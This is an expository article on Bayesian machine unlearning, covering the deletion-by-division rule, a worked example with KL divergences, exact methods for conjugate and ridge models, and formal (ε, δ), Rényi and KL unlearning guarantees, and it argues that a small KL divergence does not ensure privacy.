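# Bayesian Unlearning Methods and Their Lack of Formal Guarantees

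## What it means for a Bayesian model to forget data

Bayesian unlearning is the problem of removing the influence of chosen training records from a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over the values its parameters might take, given the data. Unlearning methods try to turn the distribution learned from all the data into the one that would have been learned without the chosen records, using less computation than retraining. Most methods state their aim as a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between their result and the one retraining would have produced, but few come with a proof that they achieve it.

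The demand comes largely from data protection law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. The right is not absolute: it rests on six grounds, among them withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and the law lists exceptions. People use it all the same. In a coordinated review of 2025, 32 national authorities looked into how organisations handle such requests and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire; the resulting report, the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), ranks erasure among the most frequently exercised data rights. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, coordinates the national authorities.)

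Removing a row's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the row from a database, because training on the row has already shifted the model's parameters. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It adds that if a developer processed the data unlawfully, an authority may order the erasure of part of the dataset or, failing that, of the whole dataset or the model. Under the opinion, the authority may also consider retraining as a remedy when deciding what is proportionate.

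Retraining from scratch on the remaining data always works, but it takes about as much computation as the original training, even though the request may concern only one record among millions, and each new request requires retraining again. *Variational Bayesian Unlearning* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2020) calls this prohibitively expensive and points out that the need for a less computationally demanding method goes beyond privacy, since an operator may discover after training that some records were malicious. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) sets out the usual division between exact unlearning, which removes a record's influence completely, and approximate unlearning, which removes it in part. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, describes the accuracy of most unlearning methods as poorly understood.

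### The deletion rule

Write θ for the model's parameters and D for the full data. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, p(θ), a distribution that records what the modeller believes about θ before seeing any data. The likelihood, p(D|θ), is the probability of the observed data if the parameters were θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

p(θ|D) = p(θ) p(D|θ) / p(D)

The result is the posterior, the distribution over θ given the data. The denominator p(D) does not depend on θ and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so one can drop it and replace the equals sign with "∝" (proportional to).

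Now split D into the erased data De and the retained data Dr. Suppose that, once θ is known, the erased records carry no further information about the retained ones. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and under it the likelihood factorises: p(D|θ) = p(Dr|θ) p(De|θ). Put that into Bayes' rule and group the terms:

p(θ|D) ∝ [p(θ) p(Dr|θ)] p(De|θ) ∝ p(θ|Dr) p(De|θ)

Learning from De amounted to multiplying by its likelihood. Forgetting De is therefore division:

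p(θ|Dr) ∝ p(θ|D) / p(De|θ)

The left side is the retrained posterior, the target of all Bayesian unlearning. The right side contains the full posterior, which the operator already has, and the likelihood of the erased records. This is attractive because the retained data, usually most of the dataset, do not appear there.

Conditional independence is a reasonable assumption for survey answers or photographs that different people supplied separately, but a poor one for a time series or a social network, where the probability of one record depends on its neighbours even when θ is known. Division still works in those cases, but the divisor becomes p(De|θ, Dr), so calculating it requires the retained data.

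### One record among a hundred

For example, suppose we have 100 observations, each equal to an unknown mean θ plus normal noise of variance 1. The observations average exactly 0, and the prior is flat, which means it gives every value of θ the same weight. The full posterior is then a normal distribution centred on that average with variance 1/100 (N(0, 0.01)).

One of the records has the value 5, and its owner wants it gone. The full posterior is proportional to exp(−50θ²) and the likelihood of the record to exp(−(5 − θ)²/2). Dividing the one by the other leaves the exponent

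−50θ² + (5 − θ)²/2 = −(99/2)(θ + 5/99)² + constant

which is the exponent of a normal distribution with mean −5/99 and variance 1/99. So the retrained posterior is N(−0.0505, 0.0101). Retraining agrees: the other 99 observations must add up to −5, and their average is −5/99.

How far apart are the two posteriors? The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence answers this with one number. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over values drawn from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and the order of the arguments matters. For two normal distributions with means m₁, m₂ and variances v₁, v₂ it has a closed form:

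KL = ½ [ v₁/v₂ + (m₁ − m₂)²/v₂ − 1 − log(v₁/v₂) ]

For KL(full‖retrained), the bracket is 0.99 + 0.2525 − 1 + 0.01005, which gives a divergence of about 0.126 nats. KL(retrained‖full) is 0.128. An operator who ignores the request keeps using the full posterior and so scores 0.126, which means an unlearning method is worth running on this example only if it scores lower.

Statisticians were computing this divergence before anyone wanted it for unlearning, to find records on which an analysis depends too heavily. Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, gives a formula for twice the divergence in linear models with normal noise. It depends only on a record's residual (its distance from the fitted value) and its leverage (how strongly it pulls the fit towards itself). For a residual of 5 and a leverage of 0.01, the divergence is 0.1263 nats. The example uses an extreme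 record because the main term grows with the square of the residual, so a record of value 1 would have given only 0.005 nats.

Whether a divergence of 0.126 nats is large depends on the purpose. *Bayesian inference for scale mixtures of skew-normal linear models* (2024) calibrates the divergence caused by deleting a record by finding the biased coin that is equally far from a fair one. For 0.126 nats, that coin lands heads about 74 per cent of the time. The paper counts a record as influential only above 0.223 nats, which corresponds to 80 per cent, but this cut-off was chosen to check a regression, not to protect the person behind a record. It would not count the record of value 5 as influential, even though that record is five standard deviations from the rest.

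### When deletion is exact

In some models, the division can be done exactly. If θ can take only finitely many values, the posterior is a table of probabilities. Dividing each entry by the likelihood of the erased data at that value, then rescaling the table to sum to one, gives the retrained posterior. Conjugate models are nearly as easy. Their posterior always belongs to the same family as the prior and depends on the data only through a few running totals, the sufficient statistics. In the example, these are the count, 100, and the sum, 0. Subtracting the record changes them to 99 and −5, from which the retrained posterior can be computed directly.

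Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, carry the same bookkeeping over to a setting that people use in practice. A large pretrained network, whose weights no longer change, turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. On top sits a small linear layer fitted by ridge regression, that is, by least squares with a penalty on large weights. With the features in a matrix F and the labels in a matrix Y, the fitted weights are

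W = (S + γI)⁻¹ G, where S = FᵀF and G = FᵀY

and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Both S and G are sums over records, so a deletion request subtracts one record's contribution from each and the server solves for W again.

This gives the same point estimate as retraining, and under the Bayesian reading of ridge regression the match extends to the whole posterior. If the labels have normal noise of variance σ² and the weights have a normal prior of variance τ², with γ = σ²/τ², then the posterior is normal with mean W and covariance σ²(S + γI)⁻¹. This posterior depends on the data only through S and G, so the unlearned distribution is the same as the retrained posterior, and KL(unlearned‖retrained) is zero. Quan and colleagues show that no deterministic protocol that stores only sums of features, without the products in S, can be exact for every batch of data.

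The zero is approximate in floating-point arithmetic. On handwritten characters, with the data spread over up to 100 clients, the weights differed from those of central retraining by about one part in a billion when the server kept the sums in 64-bit precision. In 32-bit precision, the difference rose to as much as half a per cent in one of the two versions of the method. A larger limit is that the guarantee covers only the linear layer. If the pretrained network was trained on the deleted record, the record's influence on that network remains. The stored sums are also sensitive, as Quan and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked example, anyone who sees the total before and after the deletion can subtract one from the other and recover the 5.

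Exact subtraction can work beyond linear models if the designer builds the model around it. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) sort inputs into bins and store only sums and counts of prediction errors in each bin, so deleting a record means subtracting from a few totals. If only a small reserved sample shapes the bins, subtraction removes every trace of any record outside that sample. Letting all inputs shape the bins improves accuracy, but subtraction then removes a record's label and leaves traces of its input in the bins' positions. In either case, deleting a member of the reserved sample, which made up 0.5 per cent of the data in the main experiments, requires a full rebuild. Tavory and colleagues compare the label-deleting version with SISA, a standard method that trains separate models on separate slices of the data and, after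 a deletion, retrains the model for the affected slice. The label-deleting version's accuracy was within two percentage points of SISA's on 11 of 15 datasets.

### Division as the only right answer

Is the retrained posterior the right target, or merely the obvious one? Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, start from a result of 1988 in which the statistician Arnold Zellner derived Bayes' rule from an accounting of information. Zellner compared the information that goes into an update with the information that comes out, and showed that the posterior is the one distribution for which nothing goes missing. Montcho and colleagues run the account in reverse. The inputs are now the full posterior and the probability of the full data, less the contribution of the erased records. The outputs are a candidate distribution q and the probability of the retained data.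 The information loss is the difference, averaged over q:

Δ(q) = E_q[log q(θ) + log p(Dr)] − E_q[log p(θ|D) + log p(D) − log p(De|θ, Dr)]

Rearranging this expression with Bayes' rule gives KL(q‖retrained), so the loss is never negative and is zero exactly when q is the retrained posterior. Conditional independence simplifies the last term to log p(De|θ), but the proof does not need it. The proof does need the quotient p(θ|D)/p(De|θ, Dr) to have a finite integral over θ, so that it can be rescaled into a distribution. This can fail under a flat prior. Deleting all 100 records in the example leaves only the flat prior, whose integral is infinite.

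The account was set up as the mirror image of Zellner's, which arguably left little room for any other result. A further theorem in the same work assumes less of its conclusion. It covers generalised posteriors, in which an arbitrary loss function replaces the likelihood. Montcho and colleagues choose the post-deletion distribution by trading the loss on the erased data against a penalty for moving away from the current distribution. The penalty can be any of a broad class of divergences. They then require that deleting two pieces of data one after the other give the same result as deleting both at once, which only a multiple of the KL divergence satisfies. Requiring also that deleting all the data restore the prior fixes the multiple, and the resulting rule is again division by the erased data's contribution.

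*Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola, 2026) reaches the same rule from learning theory. Its distributions weight each θ by exp(−L(θ)/λ), where L is the average loss on the training data and λ is a temperature. Exact unlearning means maximising the expected loss on the erased records, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the full-data distribution, and it uses no retained data. Because L is an average, the result matches retraining at a temperature multiplied by the ratio of the old dataset size to the new one, which keeps the weight of each remaining record unchanged. Retraining at the old temperature would give a different distribution. A longer paper, *A Unified Framework for Training-Dataset Aggregation and Exact Machine Unlearning* (Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola, 2026), adds another route, which combines the full-data distribution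 with one trained on the erased data alone, and extends both routes to data spread over many clients.

All of this determines the target but not how close a practical method comes to it. Computing Δ(q) for a given q requires the exact full posterior and the probabilities p(D) and p(Dr), none of which is known for a neural network. Montcho and colleagues identify the error of an approximate method as its KL divergence from the retrained posterior; the size of this error depends on the method and the distribution the method starts from.

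### Stand-ins for a posterior nobody can compute

Computing p(D), the denominator of Bayes' rule, requires integrating the prior times the likelihood over every possible θ. This is infeasible with thousands or millions of parameters, so practitioners replace the posterior with one of several approximations.

Variational inference searches a family of manageable distributions, such as all normal distributions, for the member q that minimises KL(q‖full posterior). The unknown p(D) enters this divergence only as a constant, so minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the evidence lower bound, which is the average log-likelihood of the data under q minus KL(q‖prior). (Variational unlearning minimises a counterpart, the evidence upper bound.) The objective penalises q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for missing places where the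 posterior has some. As Nguyen and colleagues note, this often makes the approximation q too narrow.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak, the single most probable θ. An optimiser finds the peak, and the inverse of the negative log-posterior's curvature there gives the covariance. In the example, the negative log-posterior is 50θ² plus a constant, so its second derivative is 100 and the approximation gives the exact variance, 1/100. To delete a record, one can subtract its curvature, which leaves 99, and take one Newton step from the old peak to the new one at −5/99. Both answers are exact only because the example's posterior is normal. If a posterior is lopsided or has several peaks, the approximation describes only the area around one peak. For a large network, the full curvature matrix is too large to compute because it has one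 entry for every pair of parameters, so in practice people keep only its diagonal or some blocks.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) represents the posterior with samples instead of a formula. A program walks randomly through the parameter space, accepting or rejecting each proposed move according to the ratio of the posterior at the new point to the posterior at the old one, in which the unknown p(D) cancels. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. But any actual run is finite, neighbouring samples resemble each other, and there may be no sign that the walk has yet to find an important region. A list of samples has no density from which to divide out the erased data's likelihood. One can instead weight each sample by the inverse of that likelihood, as *Statistical inference with anchored Bayesian mixture of regressions models* (2019) describes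 for leaving out single observations, or move the samples.

### What the operator releases

How much a leftover 0.126 nats matters depends on what the operator publishes or deploys after unlearning. In the same example, suppose the operator has done nothing, and an outsider who knows the 99 retained records wants to know whether the deletion took place.

If the operator publishes the whole posterior as a mean and a variance, no randomness hides the deleted value from an outsider. The published mean is 0, but it would have been −0.0505 if the deletion had gone through. The outsider knows that the retained records add up to −5, so they multiply the published mean by 100 and subtract −5 to recover the deleted value, 5.

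A single sample is much safer. One draw from the full posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the deletion would have shifted the distribution by only 0.05. If deletion and no deletion are equally likely beforehand, an outsider who sees one draw can correctly guess which occurred at most about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Averaging undoes this protection. The mean of 10,000 independent draws has a standard deviation of 0.001, so the same shift is fifty standard deviations. KL divergence adds up over independent draws, growing from 0.126 nats for one draw to 12.6 for a hundred. An operator who reports a posterior mean, as is usual, therefore exposes far more than one who deploys a single draw.

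Nguyen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two predictive distributions is never larger than the divergence between the parameter distributions behind them, and it can be much smaller. In the example, a new observation simulated from the full posterior follows N(0, 1.01), and one simulated from the retrained posterior follows N(−0.0505, 1.0101). These distributions are only 0.0013 nats apart, a hundredth of the figure for the parameters, because the noise in the observation is much larger than the shift in the mean. The bound covers one simulated prediction. A service that returns predicted probabilities, as most classifiers do, adds no such noise. In this example, returning the predictive distribution would reveal the posterior mean, which is its centre.

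## What a formal unlearning guarantee promises

The 0.126 nats in the worked example applies to one dataset and one erased record, and it was easy to calculate only because retraining took one line of arithmetic. The operator of a large model cannot retrain to measure the unlearned model's error. They need a result that holds no matter who later asks for deletion, and most published results on unlearning methods do not provide this.

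### Objectives, measurements and guarantees

Jose and Simeone (2021), in *A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization*, propose fitting a single unlearning rule that can then handle any request. They choose the rule by minimising KL(unlearned‖retrained) averaged over training sets, requests and trained models. Even perfect optimisation of this average does not guarantee a small divergence for every request, because an average of 0.01 nats over a thousand equally likely requests is compatible with 10 nats for one person and zero for everyone else. Their theorem bounds the unlearned model's average loss on new data, not its distance from the retrained model.

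A measurement, such as the 0.126 nats, applies to one dataset and one request. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on an unlearning competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, defines success for a fixed dataset and a fixed set of erased records. That suits a contest, but a good score guarantees nothing about the next request. Measurements can also favour methods with no supporting theory. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, note that such methods have beaten certified ones on popular benchmarks.

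A guarantee is a theorem that bounds the gap to retraining for every allowed dataset and every allowed request. The worked example has no guarantee as it stands, because nothing limits how extreme a record can be. A record of value 50 would have given 12.6 nats. If the operator accepts only values between −5 and 5, the worst case for 100 records is 99 at −5 and an erased record at 5, for which KL(full‖retrained) is 0.495 nats. An operator who ignores a deletion request can therefore still state a bound of 0.495 nats, about four times the measured figure, that holds for every person in the data.

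### Differential privacy

Guarantees for unlearning borrow their form from differential privacy, a definition that limits how much any one record can affect what a program outputs. A randomised training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs. Swapping D and D′ gives the reverse inequality, so the bound runs both ways.

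Suppose an observer knows everything except whether a certain record was in the training data. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, explains that when δ = 0, seeing the output multiplies the observer's odds by at most e^ε. An observer who starts out 50 per cent sure that the record was included can become at most 73 per cent sure when ε is 1, and 52.5 per cent sure when ε is 0.1. The slack δ allows exceptions to this limit. The protection might weaken gradually on a few unusual outputs, or the program might reveal the secret outright with probability δ. The definition does not separate these cases, so the usual advice is to set δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

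If the original training was differentially private, the operator can answer a deletion request by leaving the model unchanged, because a model trained with the record already looks much like one trained without it. But a method can support deletion without being differentially private. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) observe in *Making AI Forget You* that even a program that publishes its entire dataset supports deletion, since one can rerun it without the record. Unlike differential privacy, which protects everyone from the start, unlearning protects only people who request deletion, and only after they request it.

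The extra protection of differential privacy reduces how many records an algorithm can unlearn accurately. In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) count how many of n records an algorithm can unlearn before its expected loss on new data rises more than 0.01 above the best possible. With differential privacy alone, the number grows like n/√d, where d is the number of parameters. Their own method, which uses the records to be deleted, achieves about n/d^(1/4) when the loss is convex. With 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their method can unlearn a tenth of the data, compared with a hundredth for differential privacy alone. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later determined exactly how many deletions differential privacy alone allows.

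### From exact deletion to (ε, δ)-unlearning

Ginart and colleagues open with an email from UK Biobank, a medical database, telling a researcher that some participants have withdrawn. For randomised algorithms, they require the output of deletion to have exactly the same distribution as the output of training on the retained data. They achieved this for a form of clustering by rounding the cluster centres to a grid, so that removing one record rarely changes the result.

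An appendix to Ginart and colleagues' paper relaxes the requirement, allowing the probability of any set of outputs under deletion to exceed its probability under retraining by at most a fixed factor. The bound does not limit how far the probability under retraining may exceed the probability under deletion. Suppose retraining lands in some region of parameter space 30 per cent of the time and the deletion operation never does. The bound can still hold with a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, yet an observer who sees a model from that region knows that the operator retrained. The relaxed definition lacks both the bound in the other direction and the additive slack of (ε, δ)-unlearning, which later papers often credit to Ginart and colleagues.

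Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, supplied both. Write U for the unlearning algorithm. It satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every permitted De and every set of outputs S,

Pr[U(A(D), D, De) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(Dr) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A(Dr) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[U(A(D), D, De) ∈ S] + δ

Guo and colleagues stated this for a single erased record, and it has the same form for a larger De. Suppose an observer has a model and must decide whether it was unlearned or retrained, and let S be the set of outputs for which they answer "unlearned". With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an observer who mislabels 1 per cent of retrained models as unlearned can correctly identify at most 2.7 per cent of unlearned ones. The second inequality limits the opposite strategy, in which the observer looks for outputs that only retraining would produce.

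Unlearned parameters can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each record affects its own weight. With a penalty on large weights, a weight stays at zero unless its record was in the training data. If an unlearning method shrinks the weight to 0.001, anyone who sees that it is not zero knows that the record was there. The method therefore has to add noise to hide the remaining difference.

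Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, extended the definition from one deletion to a sequence of additions and deletions. They also distinguished the model an operator publishes from the one the operator keeps. In their basic scheme, the operator stores precise parameters, publishes a noisy copy, and starts the next update from the precise version. The guarantee covers only the published copy, so it doesn't hold against anyone who can read the stored parameters. They call an algorithm "perfect" if the stored state also meets the definition.

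Sekhari and colleagues changed the reference in this comparison from the output of the training algorithm on Dr to the output of the unlearning algorithm when it is given a model trained on Dr and an empty request. This lets an operator train without noise and add it only at the unlearning step, so models that never receive a deletion request don't lose accuracy to noise. The definition covers up to m deletions at once and allows the unlearning algorithm to use stored summaries of the data, but not the data themselves.

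None of these definitions requires the model to contain no information about the erased records. If a retained record is a near copy of an erased one, a model retrained without the erased record will still contain much of the same information, and a perfectly unlearned model may too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes the name "untraining" because the formal definition requires removing only what the model learned by training on the erased records.

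### Rényi unlearning

A single pair (ε, δ) says little about how large the rare exceptions are. Let P be the distribution of unlearned models and Q that of retrained ones. The privacy loss of an output θ is log(P(θ)/Q(θ)), the amount by which seeing θ moves the observer's log-odds towards "unlearned". The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α] = 1/(α − 1) · log E_P[exp((α − 1) · privacy loss)]

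In the second form, at order 10, an output with a privacy loss of 1 has weight e⁹ (about 8,100) in the average, and an output with a loss of 2 has weight e¹⁸ (about 66 million), so rare but revealing outputs dominate. As α falls to 1, the divergence becomes KL(P‖Q), the plain average of the privacy loss. As α grows without limit, it becomes the largest possible loss.

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, whose method adds noise to gradient descent, define (α, ε)-Rényi unlearning as the condition

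max{ D_α(P‖Q), D_α(Q‖P) } ≤ ε

for every pair of datasets that differ in one record. They take the maximum because a bound in one direction cannot control both of the observer's errors, false accusations and missed detections.

Mironov's conversion turns such a bound into the (ε, δ) form, and the proof is short. By Markov's inequality, the probability under P that the privacy loss exceeds t is at most exp((α − 1)(ε − t)). Setting this equal to δ gives t = ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1). Outside an event of probability δ, then, P is never more than e^t times Q. The same argument works with P and Q exchanged. So (α, ε)-Rényi unlearning implies

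(ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-unlearning, for any δ between 0 and 1.

In the worked example, suppose the operator ignores the request and releases one draw from the full posterior. At order 10, the Rényi divergences are 1.16 for full‖retrained and 1.40 for retrained‖full. With δ = 0.00001, the conversion gives 1.40 + 11.51/9, or about 2.68. Apart from the slack δ, the observer's odds can move by a factor of up to 14.6, although the KL divergence was only 0.126 nats. This calculation covers one dataset, so it is still a measurement rather than a guarantee. At orders of 100 and above, the larger divergence is infinite because the retrained posterior is slightly wider than the full one, so the ratio of their densities grows without limit in the tails.

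The conversion is loose. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) proves a tighter version, which lowers the 2.68 to 2.32, and *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of both conversions. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that the tightest result requires orders below 1, which the usual conversions ignore.

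### The KL version

Jose and Simeone call an unlearning algorithm ε-certified if

KL(unlearned‖retrained) ≤ ε

The unlearned distribution here includes the randomness of both the original training and the unlearning step. In work on MCMC samples, the same condition is called ε-knowledge removal. Under this condition, when a model has been unlearned, the observer's log-odds move towards the truth by at most ε on average. The bound applies in only one direction, and Jose and Simeone state it for a given D and De. It could be required of all datasets, but their averaged objective would not guarantee that. Mironov's conversion to an (ε, δ) guarantee does not help either, because log(1/δ)/(α − 1) grows without limit as α falls to 1.

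| Definition | Quantity bounded | Directions | Over outputs | Over datasets and requests | What an observer can still infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ)-differential privacy | Probability ratio, with slack δ | Both | Worst case | All datasets one record apart | Odds that a record was used shift by up to e^ε, apart from the slack |
| Relaxed deletion of 2019 | Probability ratio | Unlearned over retrained | Worst case | All | Sometimes, with certainty, that the operator retrained |
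| (ε, δ)-unlearning | Probability ratio, with slack δ | Both | Worst case | All permitted | Odds of "unlearned" shift by up to e^ε, apart from the slack |
| (α, ε)-Rényi unlearning | Rényi divergence | Both | Average dominated by large losses | All datasets one record apart | As above, with the larger ε that the conversion gives |
| KL-certified unlearning | KL(unlearned‖retrained) | One | Plain average | The given pair | Little on average, but possibly a great deal from rare outputs |

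### What makes a guarantee usable

A bound of the right form is useful to an operator only if they also know what the unlearned model is compared with, how to compute the bound without retraining, whether its assumptions hold, and what happens when more deletion requests arrive.

Definitions of unlearning differ in the reference procedure they use. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) specifies only "a suitable retraining procedure". In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) require only that the unlearned model resemble the output of some algorithm that has no access to the erased data. Their definition includes those of Guo and Sekhari as special cases. It also admits an unlearning algorithm that discards the model and returns all zeros, since the reference can return zeros too, so accuracy has to be proved separately. A fixed reference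 can instead make the definition too strict. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) describes an algorithm that returns one constant if the request is empty and another constant if it is not. The output reveals nothing about the data, but the algorithm fails Sekhari's definition. In Bayesian unlearning the reference is normally the exact retrained posterior. An operator who uses variational inference would get only an approximation of that posterior by retraining, so a guarantee has to state whether its reference is the exact posterior or the approximation.

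The bound is awkward to compute because it includes the retrained model. Guo and colleagues avoid this for linear classifiers by using the gradient of the loss on the retained data. The gradient is zero at the retrained parameters, so its size at the unlearned parameters measures the remaining error. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, they prove that the gradient's size after one deletion is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of records and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With a million records and λ = 0.01, this limit is 0.01. The operator adds enough randomness during training to hide a gradient of that size, and can check that it is enough without retraining.

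The main theorem of Neel and colleagues assumes that every record's loss has curvature between two positive constants, m and M, and slope at most L. Gradient descent then approaches the optimum at a known rate, so retraining and updating both end within a known distance of it, and Gaussian noise can mask the gap between them. For L = 1, m = 0.1, M = 1 and 10,000 initial records, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ten gradient steps per deletion require noise with a standard deviation of 0.0061 on each parameter. With twenty steps, the required standard deviation falls to 0.0007.

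Logistic regression with a penalty can meet these conditions, but a neural network does not. Koloskova and colleagues object that earlier theorems for non-convex losses still require smoothness, and often require a smoothness constant that nobody can compute for a large network. In their method, the operator shrinks the starting parameters and each gradient to at most a fixed length, so the limits hold whatever the data and the loss function are. Enforcing a condition this way seems much safer than assuming it holds. It has not become the norm, however, and in 2026 Van Waerebeke and colleagues still described strong convexity as a standard assumption.

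Some guarantees weaken as deletion requests accumulate. In Guo's method, the bound on the leftover gradient grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so the randomness added at the start is enough for only a limited number of them. The updates of Neel and colleagues shrink the errors left by earlier updates, so the noise stays constant over any number of requests, as long as the dataset never falls below half its original size.

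The order of requests can also matter if people decide to request deletion after seeing the model. Ginart and colleagues show how this breaks one of their own clustering methods, which randomly assigns records to the leaves of a tree. An adversary who can read the server and always deletes from the same leaf produces an uneven tree, which retraining from scratch would not produce. *Forget Unlearning* makes the same objection to the definitions of Guo and Sekhari, which place no condition on how requests depend on the model. Neel and colleagues state that their basic algorithms withstand requests chosen this way.

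The standard definitions compare one unlearned model with one retrained model, so they do not protect against an observer who kept a copy of the old model and could recover a deleted record by comparing it with the new one. Neel and colleagues add fresh noise to every model they publish, so the versions before and after deletion together satisfy (2ε, 2δ)-differential privacy.

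## Why a small KL divergence does not ensure privacy

As before, P is the distribution of unlearned models and Q is the distribution of retrained ones. The privacy loss is random because it depends on which θ the operator releases, and KL(P‖Q) is its mean. An (ε, δ) bound instead limits the upper tail of the loss, allowing losses above ε only on outputs rare enough for δ to cover. KL(P‖Q) can be small even when rare outputs have enormous losses, which privacy definitions are meant to prevent.

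Differential privacy with δ = 0 limits the largest log-ratio over all outputs and all pairs of neighbouring datasets. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, replace the maximum over outputs with an average. This gives KL privacy, which Barber and Duchi (2014) had introduced in *Privacy and Statistical Risk*. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) states the same condition as a limit of ε nats on the KL divergence for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Because every pair also appears in the opposite order, KL privacy bounds the divergence in both directions. It is therefore stricter than the KL-certified unlearning of Jose and Simeone, which bounds one direction for one dataset and one request. Any weakness that averaging causes in KL privacy is therefore also a weakness of KL-certified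 unlearning.

### A rare but revealing output

Suppose some event, such as the release of a model that reproduces the deleted record, has probability 0.001 under P and one in a billion under Q. Then

KL(P‖Q) ≈ 0.001 · log(10⁶) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0138 − 0.0010 = 0.0128 nats

and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.0010. Both are far below the 0.126 nats that an operator scored in the example with 100 records by ignoring the request. But when the event happens, the observer's odds that the model came from unlearning rather than retraining rise by a factor of a million. Someone who had put the chance at one in 10,000 is now 99 per cent sure. This happens in one release out of a thousand, so with δ = 0.00001 no ε below 13.8 satisfies the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning.

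The KL divergence stays small because it multiplies a loss of 13.8 by a probability of 0.001. The logarithm also makes it insensitive to the strength of the evidence. If retraining produced the event with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 10⁻⁹, KL(P‖Q) would rise only to 0.22 nats. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average exponential of the loss. For the original numbers, it is log(0.001²/10⁻⁹ + 0.998), or about 6.9.

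A calculation by Mironov shows how much more tightly a bound on a higher-order Rényi divergence limits the probability of rare events than a bound on KL divergence does. If the Rényi divergence of order 10 is at most 0.1 in both directions, an event with probability one in a million under one distribution has a probability of at most 4.4 in a million under the other. A KL divergence of 0.1 nats allows the same event to reach a probability of about 1.2 per cent, nearly 12,000 times as high as under the first distribution.

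Requiring the KL bound to hold for all datasets, rather than a single one, still does not exclude such cases. Barber and Duchi discuss a program that picks one of its n records at random and publishes it. Changing one record changes the probability of any event by at most 1/n, so the program does well under a definition that limits differences in probability, even though the person whose record is published loses all privacy. As one remedy, they suggest a divergence that becomes infinite when one dataset can produce an output that the other cannot. KL is such a divergence, so a KL bound does exclude this program.

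A program that adds a little noise can satisfy a small KL bound in both directions and still publish raw records almost every time it runs. Suppose a program holds 1,000 different records, each with one of a million possible values. With probability 0.999 it publishes a randomly chosen record, and otherwise it publishes a value picked at random from the million. If the operator ignores a deletion request, the program publishes that record's value about once in a thousand releases. If the operator deletes the record and reruns the program, the value appears about once in a billion releases. The KL divergences between these two output distributions are 0.0128 and 0.0010 nats in the two directions. They are the same for every such dataset and every deletion request, so the bound holds for all of them.

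Barber and Duchi write that differential privacy, unlike KL privacy, offers "privacy in hindsight". Before the program runs, each person has only a small chance of exposure, but afterwards the observer knows whose record came out and can test hypotheses about that person with near-perfect accuracy. Their formal definition of privacy in hindsight requires that an observer who learns that the output fell in some set A still make nearly as many errors as they would by guessing. This must hold for every A with probability at least δ under both datasets. If it also holds for anything computed from the output, the condition is essentially equivalent to (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

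### How small the divergence would have to be

A sufficiently small KL divergence does give an (ε, δ) guarantee. The usual route is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves a version of Pinsker's inequality for every Rényi order up to 1. A method satisfies (0, δ)-unlearning if the total variation is at most δ. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this when KL is at most 2δ², and because total variation is symmetric, KL can be bounded in either direction. For δ = 0.00001, the limit is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. The 0.126 nats in the earlier example is about 600 million times this limit.

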